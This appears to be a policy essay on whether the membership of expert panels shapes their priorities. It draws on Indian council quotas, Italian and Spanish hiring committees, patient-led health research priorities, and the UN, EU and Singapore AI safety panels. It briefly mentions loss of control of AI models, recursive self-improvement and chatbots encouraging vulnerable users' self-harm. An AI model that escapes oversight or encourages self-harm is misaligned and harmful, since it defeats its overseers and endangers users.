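Reserving posts for women also did little to help them win elections once the reservation ended. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood followed more than 25,000 councils over four elections. In Rajasthan, reserving a post did not make a woman more likely to win it at the next open election. In Uttar Pradesh, it raised a woman's chances by one to four percentage points, from a base of 15% to 19%. A temporary quota at a safety body may therefore have little effect after it ends.

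### Women on academic committees

In Italy and Spain, academics who wanted to become associate or full professors first had to qualify before a national committee in their discipline. The authorities chose the committee members from eligible professors by a similar lottery. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2017), in *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, analysed about 100,000 applications and 8,000 evaluators, from 2012 to 2014 in Italy and from 2002 to 2006 in Spain.

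Men were more successful than women with similar publication records, by 1.5 percentage points in Italy and 1.4 in Spain. Adding women to the committees did not close the gap. In Italy, an extra woman on a committee of five widened it by 0.4 to 3.3 points. In Spain, the effect of an extra woman on a committee of seven was between a 0.5-point decrease and a 1-point increase. Committees with more women did not choose better researchers, judging by candidates' publications before the decision and, in Spain, over the following five years.

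Italy published about 300,000 individual votes, which help to explain the result. On mixed committees, female evaluators rated female candidates only slightly higher than their male colleagues did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Male evaluators were harsher on female candidates when a woman was on the committee. Bagues and colleagues suggest that her presence may have made the men more conscious of being men, or made them feel freer to mark women down because the committee already looked fair. They could not test which explanation was right.

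These women had real votes on small committees, so a lack of power does not obviously explain the result. They mostly agreed with the men, whereas women in Indian villages wanted different things from their councils than men did. Bagues and colleagues also found that evaluators favoured candidates they had worked with or who did similar research. A safety body that wants to fund neglected topics might therefore gain more from a reviewer who works on one than from a reviewer of a different gender with the usual interests.

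The Italian and Spanish study is a limited guide to priority setting because its committees judged people's careers rather than choosing research topics. Women were also very rarely in the majority, so the results don't show what a mostly female committee would do. But the study does show that a quota can have a drawback without the expected benefit. Senior women are scarce, and every committee that must include them takes time from their own research.

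### How patients choose research questions

Health researchers have tried for longer than those in most fields to let the people they serve set the research agenda. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2003, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in partnerships, each of which agrees on ten priorities for research into a condition or type of care. It has supported more than 200 partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026). Each partnership raises its own funds, which cannot come from commercial sources, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (2024).

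Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, set out the process in eight steps:

1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group with an adviser from the Alliance.
2. The group runs an open survey asking which questions people want research to answer.
3. It sorts the replies and merges similar ones into a list of 40 to 70 questions.
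4. A second survey cuts the list to between 20 and 30, and the group checks that research hasn't already answered them.
5. Participants at a workshop agree on the top ten.
6. The group publishes the top ten and the shortlist.
7. It works with funders and researchers to get the questions studied.
8. It tracks what happens to them.

The design guards against several problems that affected the public trials of AI priorities. The first survey asks an open question, so organisers don't supply a list of priorities. In the second survey, some partnerships count patients' and professionals' votes separately to keep the two groups balanced, according to *Ideometrics* (2025). At the workshop, small groups rank the questions in up to three rounds, and organisers combine the rankings after each round. They also reshuffle the groups at least once, so that a forceful doctor can't steer the same few patients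 all day.

*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared these priorities with what researchers were already doing. Crowe and colleagues classified the 126 treatments mentioned in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, on conditions such as asthma, stroke and schizophrenia, and the treatments in random samples of clinical trials that recruited patients in the UK. The table uses the corrected figures from their erratum.

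| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Therapy, exercise, education, diet, social care and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Companies that sell drugs have a reason to test them, so the comparison with non-commercial trials is more informative. Even in those trials, drugs made up twice the share that they did in the partnerships' priorities. Part of the gap may come from the choice of conditions, because the trials covered every disease while the partnerships covered only 14 topics, including tinnitus and pressure ulcers. Crowe and colleagues also note that the trial registry may miss some research on non-drug treatments. Clinicians helped choose the priorities, so the table compares researchers with people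 who use research, rather than experts with lay people.

A study of a single condition avoids the first of these problems. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* (2015) found that only about 20% of clinical research on kidney disease addressed the ten priorities of patients on or near dialysis. Four of the ten received almost no attention.

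Some questions may never occur to researchers. The asthma partnership proposed breathing exercises as a research topic, and a randomised trial followed. The chair of a British respiratory research group said that without the partnership nobody would have recognised how much support the subject had.

### From a top ten to a grant

A list of priorities changes research only if somebody funds the work. In *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, the most systematic count, Tatum checked 525 questions from the Alliance's top-ten lists. Research on 17% of them, or fewer than two per list, was later funded. The share rises to 45% if it includes any other follow-up, such as a funder's brief inviting proposals. Nobody knows how many of the funded projects would have won funding without the lists, so even 17% may overstate the lists' effect.

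The newest evidence comes from *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), which matched 452 British studies, worth nearly £113 million, to the 23 questions that had reached the final workshop of a partnership on childhood cancer. About £94 million went to studies that addressed the top priority, finding more effective and kinder treatments. Five questions received no funding, including the one the children had ranked first, which was how to make being in hospital a better experience, for example with better food, internet and visiting rules.

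The match on the top priority is weak evidence of influence, because cancer funders have always paid for research on treatments. Some of the grants also date from early 2020, before the partnership had finished. The children's question may have gone unfunded partly because it looks like a request for better services, which a hospital could provide without research. But the partnership had accepted it as a research question, and none of the 30 funders in the study had paid for research on it.

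Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had worked on partnerships or used their results. They heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority, or dropped a project because it was not on a list. Researchers mostly cited the top ten priorities to strengthen applications for studies they already wanted to do. The interviewers had long experience of supporting partnerships, so they had little reason to look for failure.

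Partnerships did better when a committed organisation supported them. The eczema partnership had a patient charity to promote its list of priorities, while the cellulitis partnership had none and lost momentum. Charities that both ran a partnership and funded research could include the priorities in their strategies and calls for proposals. The Lyme disease partnership could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and seven years later no British research had addressed its priorities.

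By contrast, multi-centre studies have addressed most of the priorities set in 2015 by a British and Irish network for research in children's emergency medicine. The network's members chose those priorities without patients or families, and then did the research themselves. The case illustrates how much easier uptake is when researchers choose their own priorities, though it isn't a fair test of whether involving patients slows research, since the questions differed.

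Funders can help to close the gap. Health and Care Research Wales' *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity* advertises a standing call by the NIHR, Britain's main public funder of health research, for research on the Alliance's priorities. Patients may still need a role after the call is published. In response to a priority about managing incontinence in disabled children, the NIHR asked for a survey of current practice in the health service. Parents pointed out that this would miss what families did at home, so the researchers added that to their application. They won the grant and made two of the parents co-investigators.

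### Patients who score applications

Patients can also judge proposals directly. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of studies that compare treatments, has included patients and other non-scientists in its reviews since its first main funding round in 2012. In that round, scientists first scored 480 applications by themselves. A smaller group of scientists then joined patients and other stakeholders, such as clinicians, to score a shortlist and discuss it in person. Of the 25 applications with the best final scores, only 13 had been in the scientists' original top 25.

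That is a large change in who would get money, but the patients did not necessarily cause it. A second group of scientists might also have ranked the applications differently, since reviewers often disagree. Patients' and scientists' scores had little in common before the discussion and were closer afterwards. Scientists may have learned from patients, or patients may have deferred to scientists. To separate the two, a funder could send the same applications to randomly chosen panels with and without patients.

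### Climate and biodiversity panels

International scientific panels are closer in form to the UN's AI panel, but the evidence about them is weaker because their members aren't chosen by lottery. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, chose 721 authors and editors for its sixth assessment. About 44% came from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 37% for the previous assessment. The climate, the published research and governments' questions also changed between the two, so comparing the assessments can't isolate the effect of the new authors. The authors also assess existing studies, most of which are written by scientists in rich countries. If nobody has studied local crops in Malawi, an author from there can only point out the gap.

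IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, has stricter rules on regional representation and accepts a wider range of evidence. Its expert panel has five members from each of the UN's five regions, and its procedures provide for consulting indigenous peoples and using their knowledge alongside published science. Its 2019 global assessment reported that nature was generally declining less rapidly on indigenous peoples' lands than elsewhere, and that 72% of the indicators indigenous and local communities use to track nature showed decline.

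The assessment could not have included that second finding without the communities' own indicators, so the wider definition of evidence added to its content. It is harder to say whether it changed the main conclusions, because conventional ecological data also showed a steep decline in nature and no parallel assessment left indigenous knowledge out. An AI panel could similarly use records of errors kept by moderators or benefit claimants as evidence, whether or not any of them had a seat.

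### Money, votes and questions in AI safety

Control of a budget seems to matter most. The heads of Indian councils could direct public money, and health charities could fund the priorities they had helped to choose, while partnerships without money had to persuade someone else. Most AI panels are like those partnerships. The UN and EU scientific panels write reports and give advice but fund no research. The UK institute's Alignment Project had money to award, but only for work on misalignment, so more varied reviewers could have changed only which of those projects won. To move money to another risk, they would have had to help write the scope, and none of the composition rules for AI panels covers who does that.

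Women on the Italian and Spanish committees had full votes, but this did not help female candidates, because a vote changes little if its holder agrees with everyone else. Holding a top post may matter more, as the contrast between ordinary seats and top posts in West Bengal suggests. The UN panel comes close to reserving a top post, since one of its two co-chairs must be from a developing country. But a co-chair leads the writing of a report and, unlike the holders of top posts in West Bengal, does not control spending on wells or roads.

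A defined question is the easiest condition for AI safety bodies to meet. Tatum found that health priorities were more likely to be funded if they specified the people concerned, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. "Make AI safe for everyone" would fail this test, but "Do a chatbot's safeguards against self-harm work as well for teenagers writing in Yoruba as for those writing in English?" would come close to passing, and is specific enough for a testing team to start work on. Checking whether research has already answered a question is harder in AI than in medicine, because a safeguard that worked in one model may fail in the next. A safety body that used the Alliance's method would need to repeat that check with each major release.

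## What broadly composed AI panels have put on their agendas

The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members come from 37 countries, published its first report on 1 July 2026. Readers can now compare the agenda of this unusually international panel with those of other expert groups. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised reservations in Indian villages, because the panels differ in much more than their members. But if broad membership had a large effect on priorities, some sign of it should appear in what these panels write.

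### Two reports, one scientist in charge

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. The table compares that edition with the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Excluding summaries and references, the UN report is about 36 pages long and the *International AI Safety Report* about 133.

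| Topic | Pages in the *International AI Safety Report* | Pages in the UN report |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 | Less than 1, spread over several sections |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 | A few sentences |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 1.5 |
| Manipulation and false information | 7 | 4.5 |
| Jobs and the economy | 5 | 2 |
| Children, culture and languages | No section | 3.5 |
| Science, health, education and farming | No section | 3 |
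| Environment | No section | Two short paragraphs |

Bengio had a leading role in both documents, but their agendas differ. Relative to its length, the UN report gives more than twice as much space as the other document to manipulation and false information (about 12% against 5%) and less than half as much to loss of control.

The two groups had different instructions, so the UN panel's wider membership does not explain the whole difference. The General Assembly told the UN panel to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks, which accounts for the pages on farming and education. It also limited the panel to non-military matters, which the panel took to exclude chemical and biological misuse wherever it concerned the military. Bengio had narrowed the *International AI Safety Report* partly to complement the UN panel's work, so the two documents would probably have differed even if the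 same people had written both.

The choice of writers may also have mattered. The *International AI Safety Report* lists 33 writers besides Bengio, nearly all of them at European or North American organisations. The national nominees only gave feedback. The UN panel's members wrote their own report, with drafting help from staff of the United Nations University. But Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, who sit on the UN panel, were also senior advisers on the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UN panel cites repeatedly.

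### A list written before the report

A reader looking for poorer countries' concerns in the UN report will find some, so it is fairer to check the report against a list written beforehand. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), published in April, lists three priorities: AI's economic impacts, access to AI and a share in its benefits, and the fragmented state of international governance. Danish works at the South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up in Geneva, but was expressing personal views. Under each priority, Danish made specific requests of the panel. The table compares seven of them with the report.

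| Priority | Request | What the UN panel wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impacts | Assess who gains from AI and who bears the costs | Partly met: calls this the "unresolved core question" but has little evidence from poorer countries |
| Economic impacts | Estimate the value of data that companies extract from the Global South | Not met: no estimate |
| Access and benefits | Assess access to models and infrastructure | Met: a full section and figures on computing power |
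| Access and benefits | Assess existing schemes for sharing AI's benefits | Not met: mentions possible measures but evaluates none |
| Access and benefits | Examine technology transfer and cooperation among developing countries | Not met: no discussion |
| Governance | Map the forums that discuss AI | Partly met: lists the main ones |
| Governance | Check whether the Global South is represented in them | Partly met: says 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are outside major discussions |

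The panel took up all three priorities but fully met only one request in seven. The specific requests are a harder test than the broad priorities, because almost any UN report on AI would mention inequality and governance. The panel also had only a few months to meet those requests. It could not grant some of Danish's other requests. For instance, Danish wanted it to advocate funding for developing countries' participation in AI forums, but its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

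The *International AI Safety Report* would score lower on the same list. It has a section on jobs, and it estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It has no section on benefit sharing or international forums. But the UN panel's mandate also included helping to improve countries' capacity in AI, so its higher score may reflect that mandate more than its members' nationalities.

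A panel can also take up a subject without treating it as the subject's advocates would like. The UN panel suggests that investment in local infrastructure, perhaps with help from a proposed Global Fund on AI, could reduce countries' dependence on foreign technology. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that a country's own firms may build its data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The country would then have more AI capacity but not necessarily more control.

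### Traces of individual members

The UN report's references give more direct evidence that particular members influenced its content. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations for useful AI, although models serve only a small fraction of the world's 7,000. This estimate comes from a paper that Anna Korhonen, the member from Finland, co-wrote. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates was the lead author of another source, on improving models' performance in African languages. The report's full-page explanation of why models produce fluent text more easily than true text draws on an article Schölkopf co-wrote.

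Ressa's influence is visible too. She has worked on disinformation for much of her career as a journalist, and told reporters at the launch that without facts, truth and trust "we don't have a shared reality". One of the panel's eight main findings is that AI can erode "the shared reality". According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Ressa also said members had held a "big discussion" about producing a separate brief on children. The panel has since listed child safety as a possible topic for future briefs.

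These cases suggest that membership matters, but mainly through members' expertise. Alhanai isn't from the countries whose languages she studied, and being German doesn't lead a person to study why chatbots invent facts. A panel with the same nationalities but different specialists might have left these subjects out, though it might still have included them, since the actual panel cites plenty of work on languages by non-members.

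Nationality could nevertheless be especially useful on questions of language. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A Tigrinya speaker would notice this immediately, while an engineer who reads only English would have to know to look for it. The panel also points out that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text, and that safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as scams that use East African mobile-money services.

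Kenya's membership in the international network of AI institutes should make it easier for the network to test models in Swahili. But a Swahili test would not prove that Kenya's membership caused it, because any institute can hire translators. Outsiders would need to know which institute proposed each language and whether the network had rejected other languages for lack of speakers. A record of proposals would be quite informative, because an institute from a country where few people speak Swahili would be unlikely to propose it without outside prompting.

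### New topics without new kinds of members

The Singapore Consensus is a list of priorities for AI safety research that has gone through two editions, which makes it possible to see whether its topics changed when its contributors did. The first came out of a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, sorted the research into three areas:

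- assessing the risks of AI systems
- developing systems that people can trust
- controlling systems after their release

The second conference, in May 2026, also had more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that other safeguards don't prevent. The 2025 edition had treated this as a small part of control. The new edition also calls for safety tests in many languages and has a guide for policymakers with separate entries on child safety and mental health.

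Adding two countries is unlikely to explain these changes. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee stayed on for the 2026 steering committee. Six people joined them, three from Chinese organisations, two from Singaporean ones and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. None of the six represents a child protection or mental health organisation.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues instead give the rise in harmful incidents as the reason. They cite the spread of AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, and suicides in which chatbots had sometimes encouraged vulnerable users' harmful beliefs and plans. Public evidence of harm can therefore broaden an agenda even if the same kinds of people write it. A child-protection specialist might have pressed for the subject sooner, but there is no way to tell from the two editions.

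Both editions cover only technical research on general-purpose AI and exclude policy research, so some priorities could not have appeared in either, whoever attended. For example, a labour lawyer at the conference could have proposed a better way to measure AI's effects on workers, but not a study of which employment laws would protect them.

### The EU panel's special meeting

The EU's scientific panel contrasts with the UN's. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. The meeting also covered "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. All three are central concerns of AI safety in the narrow sense.

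The EU and UN panels each have members of 37 nationalities, but their concerns differed, so the number of nationalities does not determine how broad a panel's agenda is. The EU panel's job better explains why it chose incidents in which models escape control, because it is supposed to raise such incidents with regulators. The Commission also recruited members for expertise in subjects such as model evaluation and cyberattacks.

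The EU panel's nationalities are mostly European, however, so the comparison does not rule out that having more members from Africa, Asia and Latin America would affect a panel's agenda. The panel's leadership may matter too. Its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and Song and colleagues listed him in 2025 under the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. One meeting is also weak evidence of a panel's whole programme. Comparing all the subjects on which the EU panel advises over its two-year term would be more informative.

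### Does the UN panel overemphasise catastrophe?

Tucker and colleagues criticize the UN panel's report for emphasizing frontier AI and catastrophic risk while giving "much thinner treatment" to the inequalities and scattered harms that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the panel has not explained how it selected and ranked its topics. Readers therefore can't tell whether a topic is prominent because the members judged it important after careful comparison or because of who the members were.

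The complaint about method is sound. The panel says it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but it gives no criteria for choosing them. It also publishes no scores, votes or longer list of candidate topics. Even a brief table of the topics members considered, with their reasons for dropping some, would have answered much of the criticism.

The complaint about emphasis is only partly right. In the chapter that sets out findings by subject, about five and a half of the 18 pages cover human rights, democracy, culture and children, while two and a half cover security, alignment and the environment combined. The word "catastrophic" appears only twice outside the references. But the panel's most prominent messages are closer to what Tucker and colleagues describe. The "central warning" on the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot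 keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. At the launch, Ressa's three headlines were that progress is not slowing, that power is concentrating and that "control is not guaranteed".

The panel's members justify concentrating on advanced AI by arguing that capabilities are improving faster than regulators can respond, that companies set their own thresholds for dangerous models, and that countries' rules conflict. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for firm evidence may find it too late to act, and warn that some mistakes with AI may be irreversible. Irreversibility is the best reason to study a serious risk before it has caused much harm, because a government can correct a biased benefits system but may not be able to regain control of a system that has spread beyond its operators' reach.

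Severity can also justify attention to an unlikely event. Suppose a faulty medical system will certainly cause 20,000 deaths, while there is a 1% chance that AI will help someone start a pandemic that kills five million people. The pandemic's expected death toll is 50,000, so by this measure the pandemic deserves more attention. If its probability is 0.1%, the expected toll falls to 5,000 and the medical system comes first.

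The ranking therefore depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows well. The panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about AI-assisted biological attacks by individuals or groups. By contrast, it cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Biological attacks may still belong first because of their severity, but readers need to know roughly what probability the panel had in mind. They also need to know how it compared deaths with harms such as abuse or discrimination, which is partly a question of values.

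Another critic sees Bengio's influence in the panel's wording. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". This definition mentions neither people nor objectives, whereas one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 referred to "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio connects the omission with Bengio's warnings about systems that act in ways their designers don't expect.

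This is weak evidence of Bengio's influence. The OECD removed "human-defined" from its own definition in 2023, more than two years before the UN panel first met, and the EU's AI Act also leaves the term out. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel elsewhere attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", which people make. The wording may still matter if governments copy it into law, but the panel's composition isn't needed to explain it.

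### Agreement and what it leaves out

Ressa gave reporters a very different account of how the panel's membership affected its conclusions, describing the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Differences between nations had not been the hardest part, she said, because scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place".

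Ressa had good reason to present the panel as united at its launch, but if she is right, the members' nationalities did not divide them much. That would support the panel's claim to speak for science in general and undermine one of the main arguments for geographic quotas, that people from different regions would choose different priorities. However, all the members were established experts, and many had trained or worked in the same few countries.

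A search for agreement can also hide members' initial differences. Suppose five of the 40 members wanted a chapter on the people who label data for AI companies, and the others thought the subject minor. If each chapter needed broad support, the final report would look the same as if those five had never joined. The panel mentions data labelling only briefly, as one stage of a supply chain that needs further study.

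The panel says that its members broadly agree on the findings and that none has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues call this a "smoothed" consensus, because the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement. They recommend that it publish competing views, the evidence for each, and summaries of its meetings. A record of disagreements would be more valuable than the agreed text to anyone studying membership, because it would show what individual members had tried to add.

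### Money and conflicts of interest

Undeclared interests are a more serious problem than disagreement among members because they could influence a panel's agenda without anyone outside it noticing. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on an investigation by Byline Times, a British news outlet, that found close ties between the UN's AI panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose technology the panel assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

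A tie like this is a reason for scrutiny, but it doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding or show which way a bias would run. A donor with a stake in an AI company might prefer a lenient report, while one who also funds research on dangerous AI might prefer an alarming one. To test for influence, outsiders would need to know which members had which ties, which sections they drafted and whether they withdrew from any discussions.

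Members must disclose their interests and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. The promise protects better against orders from an employer or a ministry than against the influence of a friendly funder, who may never need to give an instruction.

The panel's own funding raises a similar question, because its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel did not publish the amounts or any conditions. They call for a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw. They also call for donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work. Pooling would help with donors' influence but not with members' own ties.

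### Other explanations for what the panels wrote

The ideal test of how membership affects an agenda would give two panels the same mandate, chair, staff and sources, and vary only the members. No pair of AI panels comes close to this. Differences in mandate are the easiest to see, but differences in chair, staff and sources make it just as hard to attribute a panel's agenda to its members.

Leadership is one factor that can affect a panel's agenda. Bengio and Ressa, the co-chairs, presented the UN report and could decide which findings to mention first. With different co-chairs, the same 40 people might have opened with the neglect of most of the world's languages. The members elected both co-chairs, so a more varied panel might choose different leaders and change its agenda indirectly.

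The staff may also have influenced the agenda. The UN report lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including three from the cultural agency UNESCO, two from the human rights office and two from the International Telecommunication Union. Human rights and culture both feature prominently in the report. The drafting staff answer to the panel on content, and the United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Still, the people who take notes and prepare drafts can affect which points end up in the report. By contrast, the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and Bengio's institute in Quebec, both of which work on the risks of advanced models.

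The rules leave plenty of room for such influence. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN panel and adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would settle its working methods. Governments also had not wanted the UN's technology office to run the secretariat alone, preferring to draw on several agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, and Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation between the office's policy work and the panel's science.

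The third is the research that already exists. The UN panel's task is to summarise published studies, and the panel acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries. On employment, for example, it can report a relative decline of about 15% for young American workers in jobs exposed to AI and almost no effect in Denmark. If nobody has studied Ugandan workers, a member from Uganda can only point out the gap, like the UN climate panel's authors.

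Time pressure made existing summaries even more attractive. Ressa said that the members, most of whom were strangers in February, wrote the report in about a month and a half. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. A panel in that position will naturally rely on recent reviews such as the *International AI Safety Report*, and so take on some of the priorities of the panels that wrote them.

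The UN panel could make its next report, due in May 2027, much more useful as evidence by having each member privately list the ten topics they think most important before discussion begins. The secretariat could later publish the lists grouped by region, gender and discipline. If the groups' lists were similar, members' backgrounds would have had little to do with their priorities. If the lists differed but the final report matched only one group's, the problem would lie in how the panel reached agreement.
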